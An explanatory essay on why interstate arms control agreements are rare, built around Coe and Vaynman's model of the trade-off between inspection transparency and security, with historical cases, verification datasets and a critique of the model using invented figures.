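# Why arms control is rare: the transparency–security trade-off

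## How rare arms control is, and why that is puzzling

Arms control is an agreement between states that limits what weapons or forces they build, hold, test or deploy. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great naval powers accepted limits on their battleships. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Such agreements are rare, and most states, most of the time, arm without any agreed limit. This is puzzling because weapons are expensive, and rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit them.

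Political scientists disagree about why arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections are much of the reason. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying can also reveal secrets that the inspecting side could use against that state.

### Watching a rival

Arming means investing in military capability that improves a state's prospects in a conflict, such as a new missile factory or a larger bomber fleet. A state that has agreed to limits on arming will want to know whether its rival is keeping them, and it can check with or without the rival's help. Checking without help is called unilateral monitoring, and it uses satellites to photograph missile silos, listening stations to pick up radio traffic, and spies to report from the dockyards.

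Cooperative monitoring, such as inspections, declarations of what a state owns, and agreed overflights, needs the monitored state's consent. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes an example from the INF Treaty. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

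Verification is the judgement, made after inspection, of whether a state is complying. At Votkinsk, this meant deciding from what inspectors saw whether Moscow was still making the banned missile. The factory also made a missile that the treaty allowed, as Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix to their article, and the two looked alike from outside. Opening every container would have settled the question, but inspectors would also have learned a good deal about the permitted missile. Anything inspectors learn beyond whether the state is complying is collateral information.

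### The bargain that rivals miss

The puzzle about arming builds on an older one about war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when fighting destroys so much. Suppose two states quarrel over a province, and both expect that a war would leave one of them holding two-thirds of it. Both would be better off drawing the border there at once and sparing the soldiers and cities that a war would destroy. Anyone who wants to explain a war therefore has to explain why the two sides did not reach such a bargain.

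Coe and Vaynman apply this reasoning to arming. States arm because a stronger military gets them a better settlement of their disputes, even if they never fight. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals are dividing something worth 100. Each spends 10 on weapons, the weapons cancel out, and each gets 50, which leaves each with 40. Had they agreed not to arm, each would have kept the full 50. The argument also holds if one side is better at arming. Suppose the weapons would have moved the split to 60–40, leaving the two sides with 50 and 30. They could instead agree to the 60–40 split without arming, and each would save 10. If anything, arming is harder to explain than war, since wars are rare and nearly every state arms.

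This puzzle assumes that rivals can gain from mutual restraint, which not everyone accepts. In her later book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman acknowledges a school of thought that holds that states put their security first and rely only on military advantage or very good defences. On that view, a treaty mostly records what powerful states already wanted to do. Vaynman sets this dispute aside and asks when states that could gain from an agreement reach one.

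The world's militaries cost $2.7 trillion in 2016, about 2.2% of world output, according to a figure Coe and Vaynman take from the World Factbook of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). To indicate how large the gains from arms control might be, their appendix estimates the cost of some other uses for the money. Raising the income of everyone then living on less than $1.90 a day to that level would have cost at most $266 billion a year. The total would still have been less than $1.2 trillion with the addition of bed nets for everyone exposed to malaria without one, testing and treatment for everyone with HIV, and a 50% increase in the world's research spending.

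The latest total comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) puts world military expenditure in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5% of world output, the highest share since 2009. This total is not comparable with the CIA's $2.7 trillion for 2016, probably because the CIA converted currencies by what they buy at home and SIPRI used market exchange rates. SIPRI reports growth of 41% between 2016 and 2025, which implies a 2016 total of only about $2 trillion by its method. The CIA's figures also imply a world economy of roughly $123 trillion in 2016, larger than the roughly $115 trillion that SIPRI's imply for 2025.

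Neither total measures what arms control could save. SIPRI's figure covers salaries, benefits, fuel and administration as well as weapons, and the institute discourages calling it "arms spending" because armaments are usually a minority of it. Coe and Vaynman concede part of this, noting that not all military spending is lost to the civilian economy. They add, correctly, that half of the 2016 total would still pay for everything on their list, but even a very successful treaty would leave states with armies to pay.

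### What "rare" means

Two counts of arms control agreements both average fewer than one a year. Vaynman finds about 225 since 1713, which makes arms control, in her words, "just somewhat more frequent than interstate war". *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) uses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, which lists 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Vaynman's count is higher partly because it covers a longer period and, very likely, partly because of differences in definition. She starts from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's broad 1961 definition, which covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent or cheaper to prepare for. She also includes agreements that victors imposed on defeated states, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

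Counting treaties gives minor and major agreements equal weight, and it can treat a signature as a commitment when it is not one. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) gives the example of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales between countries. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that he was withdrawing the signature.

A more serious problem is that the count has no denominator. To say that rivals seldom limit their arms, we would want to know how many pairs of rivals had arms worth limiting and what share of them reached an agreement. Coe and Vaynman give neither figure. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* comes closer, with a dataset of every agreement proposed since 1945, including those never concluded. But the dataset omits deals that looked so hopeless that nobody proposed them, and such deals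 should be common if inspections are as dangerous as Coe and Vaynman think.

Arms control looks rarer still when measured by how much arming the treaties prevented. The interwar naval treaties restrained spending on large warships for over a decade, but the same powers kept building other weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the best-known arms control agreements, yet the United States spent at least $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on its nuclear weapons programme during the Cold War, according to a widely cited estimate that Coe and Vaynman report. In 1978, six years after the two governments signed their first limits on strategic missile launchers, the CIA estimated Soviet military spending at 11–13% of national output.

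### How many agreements let anyone check

Arms control agreements are rare, and those that let anyone check compliance are rarer still. Wan and colleagues sort the 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, someone other than the state has the right to confirm what the state reports. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. At the third, states may only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements fall into the lowest level, which has no oversight.

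In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues find 99 separate arrangements for verifying compliance at the top level, spread over 31 agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, using the same database and 99 arrangements, count 33 agreements. Either count is about a quarter of the total. The share of agreements that admit inspectors may be lower, because the top level seems to be a loose category. Wan and colleagues list the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) among the great achievements of independent inspection, yet the first SALT agreement relied on satellites and let no inspectors in.

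These arrangements are also clustered in time. Seventeen of the agreements with independent verification, more than half of the total, date from the 1990s. None date from the 2000s, and two date from the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026.

Verified agreements differ greatly in how strict their verification is. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 of them from 0 to 100 on criteria such as how many checks they provide for and how far inspectors may go. The strictest, the START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scores about 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention about 19. The researchers chose how to weight the criteria, so small differences mean little, but different weights would probably not eliminate a gap of forty points.

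In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements, according to Chennery and colleagues. This matters for the argument about secrets because the inspectors nearly always work for the rival state.

All these shares are tentative because they come from small teams who worked with the database for two days in April 2026. The centre's own study of verification since the nineteenth century was still forthcoming when it compiled the publication list in *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The general picture is probably right, though. Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi coded the same 128 agreements by a different scheme, and *Who watches the watchers* reports that she too found hard verification to be the exception, with states far more willing to talk and make declarations than to allow inspections.

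### The 40% figure

Coe and Vaynman study three settings: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the US–Soviet rivalry. They calculate from a standard dataset on national military capabilities that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. In each setting, they find that the danger of inspections hindered an agreement. They infer that this danger is common enough to explain a substantial portion of all failures to control arms.

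The inference is invalid because the 40% is the share of spending that took place inside certain rivalries, including money for weapons that nobody had proposed to limit and for weapons that a treaty did limit. Nor can a share of spending be converted into a share of failures. If three out of a hundred rivalries without a treaty accounted for 40% of the spending, a perfect explanation of those three would still cover only three failures out of a hundred. The three settings are not a random sample either. Coe and Vaynman chose them because they differ widely in period, weapons and the kind of state involved. That is a sensible way to test whether an explanation applies in different settings, but a poor way to estimate how often it holds. The evidence does support the more modest claim that the problem is no curiosity, since it arose in some of the most expensive arms races in history.

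### Why fear of cheating is an incomplete answer

Most people would say that rivals do not disarm because each side expects the other to cheat. A state that keeps its promise while its rival secretly builds weapons can end up worse off than if neither had promised anything, so both build. This explanation plainly has some merit. States routinely hide the details of their arming, and most recent theories of arming assume that rivals cannot fully see what the other is doing.

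A government cannot show a rival how hard it would fight, but it can show that it is not building a forbidden weapon by letting the rival's inspectors into every place where the weapon might be, such as a shipyard. Coe and Vaynman reason that inspectors with enough access would catch cheating as it began, so the other side could respond just as it would have without an agreement and would have lost nothing by signing. It would not need to trust the rival, or even to know whether the rival's intentions were peaceful. Inspectors' wages are normally trivial next to the cost of weapons and wars, so they are no great obstacle.

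Fear of cheating explains why states ask for inspections, but not why they so often give up an agreement rather than accept inspections.

Some violations are hard for inspectors to detect. Turning nuclear material into a warhead, for example, is small-scale work that a state can pass off as testing conventional explosives. But the work still happens somewhere, and inspectors with wide enough access would have a fair chance of finding it. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state with no violation to hide might refuse that access, because inspectors would also see other things on the site that it wants to keep secret. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and build a formal model around it.

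### What officials saw in the 1950s

Governments ran into this difficulty early in the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA examined a plan under which the United States and the Soviet Union would count each other's forces and weapons, including atomic weapons, and send inspectors to check. The agency's analysts saw that Washington wanted to make the Soviets disclose as much as possible while disclosing little itself, and they called these aims "largely contradictory". More frequent and freer inspection would leave the Soviets less room to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. The analysts used the term "collateral" information for what each side would pick up about the other's economy, weapon quality, training standards and equipment upkeep.

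The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* advised limiting what inspectors could see. It recommended that they count weapons and note their types and sizes, but not examine technical specifications or performance data. It also recommended leaving sensitive research and the manufacture of new weapons out of the plan altogether. The analysts accepted that the United States would learn less about Soviet forces as a result.

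The document's first conclusion, though, is that the Soviets would enter any such agreement in bad faith, which is the ordinary fear of cheating. Its second is that the early phases could probably be arranged so that the Americans gained more, since Moscow already knew far more about the United States than Washington knew about the Soviet Union. The analysts worried about what Soviet inspectors would learn, but they also looked forward to what American inspectors would learn. The document would have supported a Soviet official's suspicion that inspection was a form of spying.

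When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's aircraft, Moscow refused on the ground that the flights would be used for spying. In a 1959 disarmament proposal to the United Nations General Assembly, the Soviet Union said that foreign inspectors would need access to military sites, but that until disarmament was complete, a rival might use what they learned "to the detriment of national security". It proposed disarming in stages, with inspections becoming more intrusive as the weapons disappeared, but this did not lead to an agreement.

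Public statements like these are weaker evidence than the CIA paper, which the agency wrote in secret for its own government. A state that means to cheat can use complaints about espionage as cover, and internal Soviet records from the period are hard to obtain. Washington was not always candid either. Coe and Vaynman note that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that the United States would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. The early record establishes that both governments understood the problem, but not that it was the reason they failed to agree. The same failures have other possible explanations. Domestic opponents may reject any treaty as too weak to catch a cheat. Leaders may want superiority, or may favour limits only on weapons in which the rival is ahead. Wan, Tefera and colleagues argue that verification requires mutual trust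 at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that such times pass. In her book, Vaynman points to upheaval in the rival's domestic politics, which can make a government less sure that its rival will cheat and therefore willing to risk an agreement with strict monitoring.

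## The theory that inspections reassure and expose at once

The model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* has two states, A and B, which disagree over how to divide something of value. B might arm to get a larger share. A would rather B did not, and might offer it a better share now in return for restraint. No court can enforce such a deal, so it survives only if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Coe and Vaynman work out when that condition holds.

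### The moves

The two states interact over an endless series of periods. At the start of each period, A either offers B a share of whatever is in dispute or takes an action that ends the game. The action could be an invasion, a few air strikes, help for a coup, sanctions or a military build-up by A. Coe and Vaynman treat these as equivalent because all are costly and meant to preserve A's power relative to B's. Here, "conflict" means any of these actions.

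If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to cooperative monitoring or stay closed. B then accepts or rejects the offer, and rejection also leads to conflict. After accepting, B decides in secret whether to invest in arming. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, B can invest again in the next period. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, because B wants to use its new strength as leverage.

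At the start of the next period, A receives a signal about whether B invested. If B invested while closed, A finds out with probability τc (tau, with c for closed), which measures how good unilateral monitoring is. If B invested while open, A finds out with a higher probability, τo. If B did not invest, A never receives a false alarm. The same moves repeat until B is newly armed, after which the two sides only bargain.

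Both states value the future less than the present, so a payoff one period away is worth only δ (delta) times the same payoff today. If the thing in dispute is worth 1 in each period, its total value is 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ).

W is the value each state expects from conflict, and it depends on whether B is closed, open or newly armed. Arming raises B's W and lowers A's. Opening to monitoring can lower B's W and raise A's, because inspectors may find weak points, recruit informants or note the coordinates of targets. Conflict always destroys something, so the two W values add up to less than the total value at stake.

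The right-hand column below gives invented figures, which describe no real pair of states.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | weight on next period's payoffs | 0.9 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | total value of what is in dispute | 10 |
| λ | chance that one period's investment succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | cost of one period's investment | 0.1 |
| τc | chance that A detects arming while B is closed | 0.2 |
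| W_A(closed), W_B(closed) | conflict values while B is closed | 6.6 and 3 |
| W_A(armed), W_B(armed) | conflict values once B is newly armed | 3 and 6 |

### What happens without a deal

Coe and Vaynman consider only cases in which B would arm if nothing restrained it, since otherwise nobody would need a deal. This requires k < δλ[W_B(armed) − W_B(closed)]. With the invented figures, B gives up 0.1 for a one-in-ten chance of raising its conflict value by 3. That chance is worth 0.27 after discounting, so B arms.

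Under Proposition 1, if there is no deal, B stays closed and invests whenever it can, while A either tolerates this or resorts to conflict. The proof works backwards. Once B is newly armed, A offers B exactly the 6 that B could win by fighting and keeps the other 4. Before that point, A has no reason to offer more than the least B would accept, so B gains nothing by holding back.

Whether A tolerates the arming depends on how much is left to share. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that conflict follows if and only if

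W_A(closed) + M > 1/(1 − δ) − k/[1 − δ(1 − λ)].

M, the least B would accept in peace, is the larger of B's conflict value and what B could expect if it kept trying to arm until it succeeded, with no concessions from A in the meantime. The right side is the total value minus the expected cost of B's attempts to arm.

In the example, those attempts reduce the total by 0.53 on average, to 9.47. B will not take less than 3, and A can get 6.6 by fighting. Together they need 9.6, so no offer satisfies both, and A fights. Fighting leaves them 9.6 in total, and a deal that prevented both the arming and the fighting would leave them 0.4 more.

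B stays closed because opening would leave it weaker if conflict came, and A would then either attack or offer it less. Coe and Vaynman point out that B has no need to hide its arming, because A already expects it to arm.

### Deals without inspectors

In a deal, B refrains from arming and, in return, A makes better offers than it otherwise would. If A detects arming, or if A cuts its offers, both sides go back to behaving as they would without a deal. A deal does not require a signed treaty. Two rivals that quietly refrain from arming while watching each other by satellite have a deal in the model's sense, but a count of agreements would miss it. Vaynman notes in her book that states which already expect each other to cooperate can do so informally.

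Write V_A and V_B for what each side gets without a deal, and S for the surplus that a deal would save, so that S = 1/(1 − δ) − V_A − V_B. According to Proposition 2, a closed deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_B(armed) − V_B].

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from new weapons minus their cost. With the invented figures, it is 0.27 − 0.1 = 0.17. The left side is what B risks by cheating. A can offer B at most 0.4 more than B would get without a deal, because a larger reward would leave A worse off than no deal. B loses that reward if its investment succeeds, because success is public, or if the investment fails and A detects it. The chance of losing it is therefore 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28. After discounting, B's expected loss is about 0.10, which is less than the 0.17 it expects to gain, so B would cheat and A, knowing this,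 would not make the deal.

Coe and Vaynman prove the proposition in both directions. They first assume that a deal exists, give B the largest reward A would be willing to give, and show that the inequality must hold. They then assume the inequality and construct an offer that neither side would gain by abandoning.

It follows (Corollary 1) that a closed deal will occur if and only if τc reaches a minimum, τ_min, which is the transparency requirement. In the example, τ_min is about 0.41, well above the 0.2 that A's unilateral monitoring provides. If better satellites raised τc to 0.45, the two states could make a closed deal without inspectors. The minimum rises when B can arm faster or when the new weapons would change more.

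### Letting the inspectors in

If A cannot see enough from outside, B can let inspectors in. This raises the chance of detection from τc to τo, but it also gives each side a new way to break the deal. A can attack while B is exposed, and B can expel the inspectors before arming. Expelling them reveals B's intention, but A then no longer faces an exposed opponent.

Suppose that A catches B arming while B is open. A will then choose between attacking an exposed B and going back to life without a deal. Let P_A be the better of these for A, and P_B what that choice leaves B. The surplus S is now 1/(1 − δ) − P_A − P_B. Proposition 3 states that an open deal is possible if and only if both of these hold:

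δ[λ + τo(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_B(armed) − P_B]

1 + δW_A(open) − k + δ[λW_B(armed) + (1 − λ)V_B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The upper inequality is the transparency requirement again, with inspectors helping. It ensures that B would not arm in secret while the inspectors are there. The lower one is the security requirement. It checks that the total is large enough to give A at least what it could get by attacking an exposed B, and B at least what it could get by shutting the doors and arming. (The 1 at the start is the value of the current period, which the two sides have already divided by the time B can cheat.)

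If inspectors learned nothing of military use, opening would leave both conflict values unchanged. By Corollary 2, the two sides would then always make a deal, and detection would not need to be certain. In the example, any τo above 0.41 is enough.

Coe and Vaynman say that this claim holds however great B's temptation to cheat, even if B could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. With perfect inspections, A would respond to cheating no later than it would have without a deal, so signing would leave A no worse off. As long as B complied, both sides would save the cost of the weapons and of the response.

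If inspectors learn something useful, each rise in τo raises W_A(open), the value to A of attacking or out-arming a B whose secrets it knows. A can promise not to use what it learns, but B has little reason to believe the promise if A would gain by breaking it. A cannot solve this commitment problem by offering B a larger share, because every concession makes the deal worth less to A and an attack more attractive by comparison.

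τ_max is the most openness that is still safe for B. Under Corollary 3, when unilateral monitoring is too weak for a closed deal, an open deal will occur if and only if τ_min is no greater than τ_max. If the trade-off is mild, a range of inspection schemes lies between the two, but if it is severe, τ_max is below τ_min and any scheme that would reassure A would endanger B. In the basic model, B either opens or stays closed. Letting the two sides negotiate how far B opens would not help in a severe case, because no degree of openness would both reassure A and keep B safe.

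Coe and Vaynman present this as an advance on earlier theory. In 2014, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that states arm, or go to war to stop others from arming, only when one side cannot observe the other's decision to arm. Coe and Vaynman reply that B could let A observe that decision by accepting inspections, but refuses because A cannot credibly promise not to exploit the secrets it would learn.

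### The example with a trade-off

To see how the two requirements conflict, suppose that opening up shifts s × (τo − 0.2) of the value of conflict from B to A, where τo is the chance of detection and s sets how much value shifts as that chance rises. At s = 0.3, raising the chance of detection by 0.1 makes conflict 0.03 better for A and 0.03 worse for B. At s = 1.2, the same increase shifts 0.12.

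The security requirement is hard to meet. B could expect about 3.19 if it shut out the inspectors and armed, so a deal must give B at least that much, which leaves A at most 6.81. A could already get 6.6 from conflict before any inspector arrived. If inspections raise that by more than 0.21, A would rather attack than keep the deal.

| Price of transparency, s | Least τo that reassures A | Most τo that is safe for B | Open deal? |
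|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.90 | yes |
| 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.47 | barely |
| 1.2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | no |

At s = 0.3, any detection rate from about 0.43 to 0.90 supports a deal. At s = 1.2, A needs a rate of at least 0.52, but B can allow at most 0.38. The states then end up in conflict, even though B would have accepted restraint and A would have accepted proof of it.

The first column of results also rises with s, which is easy to miss because Coe and Vaynman write the transparency requirement as a single threshold. The more the inspectors learn, the larger the share A must keep to prefer the deal to an attack. That leaves less to reward B for complying, while the payoff from successful cheating stays at 6. B is therefore more tempted to cheat and A has to watch it more closely, so greater exposure raises the minimum level of inspection a deal needs as well as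 lowering the maximum it can allow.

If satellites alone gave a detection rate of 0.45, B would never have to open itself to inspection, so the security it would lose by doing so would not matter. A state that fears inspectors might therefore have some reason to want its rival to have good satellites.

### When both sides can arm

Only B can arm in the basic model, whereas most arms races involve two states that are both arming. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to let both sides arm and both open up, and they find that the main results still hold.

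In their model, a closed deal between two sides that could both cheat requires the discounted surplus to be at least as large as the sum of two ratios. Each ratio is one side's temptation to cheat divided by the chance that its cheating is detected. Monitoring has to be better because the same savings must deter both sides. If the surplus is still 0.4 and each side has a temptation of 0.17, each needs a detection rate of about 0.94 against the other, whereas 0.41 was enough when only B could arm.

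The condition for an open deal is V′_A + V′_B ≤ 1/(1 − δ), where V′ is the least a side must receive to keep the deal. That minimum depends on what the side could get by attacking its exposed rival, returning to open arming, or arming in secret while the inspectors are present. The two states can make a deal if the trade-off is mild enough for both. An open deal is impossible if the trade-off is too severe for either state, even if it is mild for the other.

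In the two-sided model, the risks of mutual exposure do not cancel out, even though each state learns things that could deter the other. A state planning an attack can shut out inspectors first and strike while its rival is still admitting them. A therefore weighs the deal against a conflict in which only B is exposed.

The appendix covers limits under which both states stay closed or both open, but it does not work out mutual limits under which only one admits inspectors. This gap matters because an open society may need inspectors to monitor a secretive rival, while the rival can learn most of what it wants from newspapers.

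### How fast A can react

Corollary 2, which says that a deal always exists when inspections expose nothing, depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short, so that λ and k are small and A can respond before B has achieved much. Their proofs of Corollaries 1 and 2 go further and let λ and k become as small as needed.

The result depends heavily on this assumption. If inspections are perfect and harmless but λ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, with every other figure in the example unchanged, B has a 30% chance of success before A can respond. The temptation to cheat rises to 0.71, while B still risks at most 0.36, so no deal is possible. The same is true for any λ above about 0.17. A more decisive weapon can also rule out a deal. With λ at 0.1, even perfect inspections fail if B's conflict value once armed is more than about 8.1.

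The verbal argument for the corollary leaves this out, because it assumes that A responds just as slowly with a deal as without one. In the example, A attacks before B has armed at all if there is no deal. By signing, A gives up that early attack and gives B a head start of one period. If the head start is short, the loss is negligible and Coe and Vaynman are right. But if B could finish a decisive weapon in the time A needs to respond, inspectors would see the work without A being able to stop it.

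Other theorists have also used this head start to explain arming. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that see what the other has built before deciding whether to attack, but cannot match it until the next period. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many weapons as the defender. Neither state is safe with zero weapons, because a rival could win by building one. Both therefore build until one more unit would not be enough for a successful attack. Each state builds one unit if attackers need a three-to-one advantage, and eleven if they need only 1.1 to one. The states in this model arm even though they have no secrets for an inspector to reveal.

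*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) presents a later model in which states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only as far as what Fearon calls a "war constraint" permits. Paying for weapons to deter a rival makes peace less valuable to a state, which gives the rival more reason to arm.

Coe and Vaynman answer in a footnote that models of this kind only appear to make arming fully observable. They argue that if a state can complete some arming before its rival sees it and reacts, its arming is in effect partly hidden. The mathematical point is fair, but it is less convincing as a defence of the claim that inspections could always solve the problem. Cooperative monitoring can shorten the time A needs to notice arming, but it may not shorten the time A needs to respond. The theory is most convincing for weapons that take much longer to build than to counter.

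### What each side knows

Everything in the model is common knowledge except B's decision to arm. Both states know, for example, how much A would gain from what its inspectors learn, and each knows that the other knows it. A therefore never misreads a refusal, and understands when B turns inspectors away because they would expose too much.

Coe and Vaynman's model assumes common knowledge, which real governments often lack. In their study of Iraq, they find that Washington was largely unaware of how dangerous inspections looked to Saddam Hussein, and that senior officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The model can explain why Iraq resisted and why no deal was safe for it, but because it assumes common knowledge, it cannot explain that American mistake.

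Doubt about s, the harm transparency does to security, could make deals rarer than the model predicts. Suppose that s is 0.3 but B believes it is 1.2. B will refuse any scheme with a detection rate above 0.38, and A needs at least 0.43, so they will miss a deal that would have been safe. A would struggle to correct B's error, because a state planning to exploit inspections would also say they were harmless. If B instead underestimates s, it might admit inspectors it should have refused.

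Uncertainty about a rival's incentives may also help states reach an agreement. Vaynman supposes that a rival has either a strong or a weak incentive to violate an agreement, and treats uncertainty as greatest when the two are equally likely. She considers two cases. In one, a wary government risks strict monitoring once it becomes less sure that its rival will cheat. In the other, a state that was sure of its rival's good behaviour begins to doubt it, and may then want a formal agreement with some light reporting. In both cases the loss of certainty leads to an agreement, which could not happen between two states that know each other's incentives exactly.

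### Splitting the difference

A can offer B any share of the disputed thing, however finely divided. This matters because the range of workable deals can be narrow. In the mild case, with s = 0.3, suppose the two states agree on inspections with a detection rate of 0.6. B will cheat unless it gets at least 31.9% of what is in dispute, but A would rather attack than give B more than 32.8%. Any deal must therefore fall within a range less than one percentage point wide.

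If the dispute were over ten equally valuable islands, giving B three would be too little and giving it four would be too much. The states could solve this by adding money or by letting the tenth island change hands from time to time, but not every dispute allows this, and governments find some things hard to share or sell. The range of acceptable divisions is this narrow because conflict in the example destroys only 4% of the total value. If conflict were more destructive, avoiding it would save more value, and less exact divisions would be acceptable.

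In the model, A bargains by making take-it-or-leave-it offers, which seems to give it a large advantage. Coe and Vaynman reply that their results depend only on whether a surplus exists, not on who gets it. This is correct if the states can divide the surplus as they please, but it does not cover concessions that can only be made in fixed amounts.

### False alarms and the cost of looking

In the model, A sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively. A deal does become harder to sustain as the rate rises, however, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

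The example shows roughly what "modest" means. Suppose that any alarm, true or false, ends the deal for good. If a compliant B sets off a false alarm in 1% of periods, the detection rate that A needs, ignoring exposure, rises from 0.41 to about 0.47. At 5% it rises to about 0.71, and at 10% even near-certain detection is barely enough. This rule is harsh, and governments can investigate an alarm before ending a deal, but the natural way to investigate is to inspect the suspect site more closely, which exposes more. False alarms therefore make the trade-off worse, which supports the theory's general direction but makes its exact thresholds unreliable.

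The model also assumes that monitoring is free. Coe and Vaynman concede that the cost of inspections alone could prevent a deal if it were high enough, but they suspect that this is rare in practice. Vaynman is a little more cautious in her later book, describing the resource costs as relatively low when states merely submit reports and "considerably higher" for frequent inspections, extra satellites or permanently installed equipment.

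In the example, inspections that cost 1% of the disputed value in each period would reduce the surplus from 0.4 to 0.3 and raise the required detection rate to 0.59, even if they exposed nothing. A cost of just over 2% would rule out a deal. Again, the example is built to have a small surplus, and Coe and Vaynman's assumption seems reasonable for most of the agreements states have discussed.

### Secrets that stay learned

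In the model, B's conflict value returns to its pre-inspection level when B stops admitting inspectors, so A's advantage lasts only while B remains open. This assumption fits a radar station that B can move or a guard rota that it can change, but it fits a bunker badly because A will still know where the bunker is.

If what inspectors learned stayed useful after they left, B would lose more by letting them in, so it would be slower to agree to a deal. But shutting them out later would protect B less, so it would also be less inclined to break the deal that way. Which effect is larger would depend on how quickly the secrets go out of date.

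In the model, exposure can only hurt B. A strong state might want inspectors to see its strength, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it would display that strength with or without a treaty, so such information cannot determine whether a deal is possible. This argument holds for most of what a government could display. It would fail if the only audience that mattered would believe only its own inspectors, working under rules that let them choose where to go.

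Everything in the example depends on s, but it is the hardest quantity to estimate, and no government publishes an estimate of how much its rival would gain from a given inspection. If analysts infer s from the outcome, they can explain any failed negotiation by calling the trade-off severe and any successful one by calling it mild. To avoid this, Coe and Vaynman examine what officials in each historical case believed at the time about the danger of inspections. They also tie severity to features of the weapon and the state that an observer could assess before talks begin.

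## Which weapons and technologies make inspection dangerous

A ban on producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon, would be easier to inspect than a ban on turning that material into bombs. Coe and Vaynman use this contrast to explain why the transparency–security trade-off is mild for some agreements and severe for others. Reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants are usually large, few in number and slow, so inspectors can visit a short list of places at intervals. Building bombs from the material is a small, quick job that could be done at many military bases. If a state could produce the material freely and had promised only not to build bombs with it, inspectors would have to search those bases and would see much else there.

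The contrast is less sharp with modern centrifuges, which can enrich uranium in a fairly small building. Iran put one such plant inside a mountain. Even so, a country has far fewer enrichment plants than military bases.

### The weapon and the state

Inspectors have to see more when a weapon is small or quick to build or deploy, when it could be at many sites, or when it looks like something the agreement permits. They also have to see more when a single violation would matter more. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a country with skilled nuclear engineers. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb would matter much less if the country already had a hundred.

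How much else inspectors learn depends largely on the state they inspect. Coe and Vaynman imagine a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the inspected sites and most of what inspectors might notice is already public. They compare it with a country whose government controls the press and whose army runs the sites and helps keep the regime in power. Inspectors there might learn about the quality of other weapons, the condition of the economy, corruption, or discontent among officers.

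Secrecy makes an arms control deal harder in two ways. A closed state is difficult to watch from outside, so its rival will insist on inspectors, and the closed state has more to lose by admitting them. Negotiators can do little about that secrecy, but they can choose what to limit, which determines the sites inspectors enter. Two states that could not safely let each other search their bases for hidden bombs might still be able to inspect each other's reactors.

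### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Most military technology also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the effect of this overlap on arms control depends on how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the military and the civilian economy.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is high when the military version looks different, engineers develop and build it differently, armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and converting the civilian version would take a long time. Heavy guns and armour make a battleship easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a microbe that could serve as a weapon may be the same one that a medical laboratory studies.

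The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production after the First World War, but many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods, and the German government argued that it needed them to pay reparations. Allied inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery meant for weapons, but often could not. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster's example of the firm Rheinmetall, which produced artillery under the guise of railway work.

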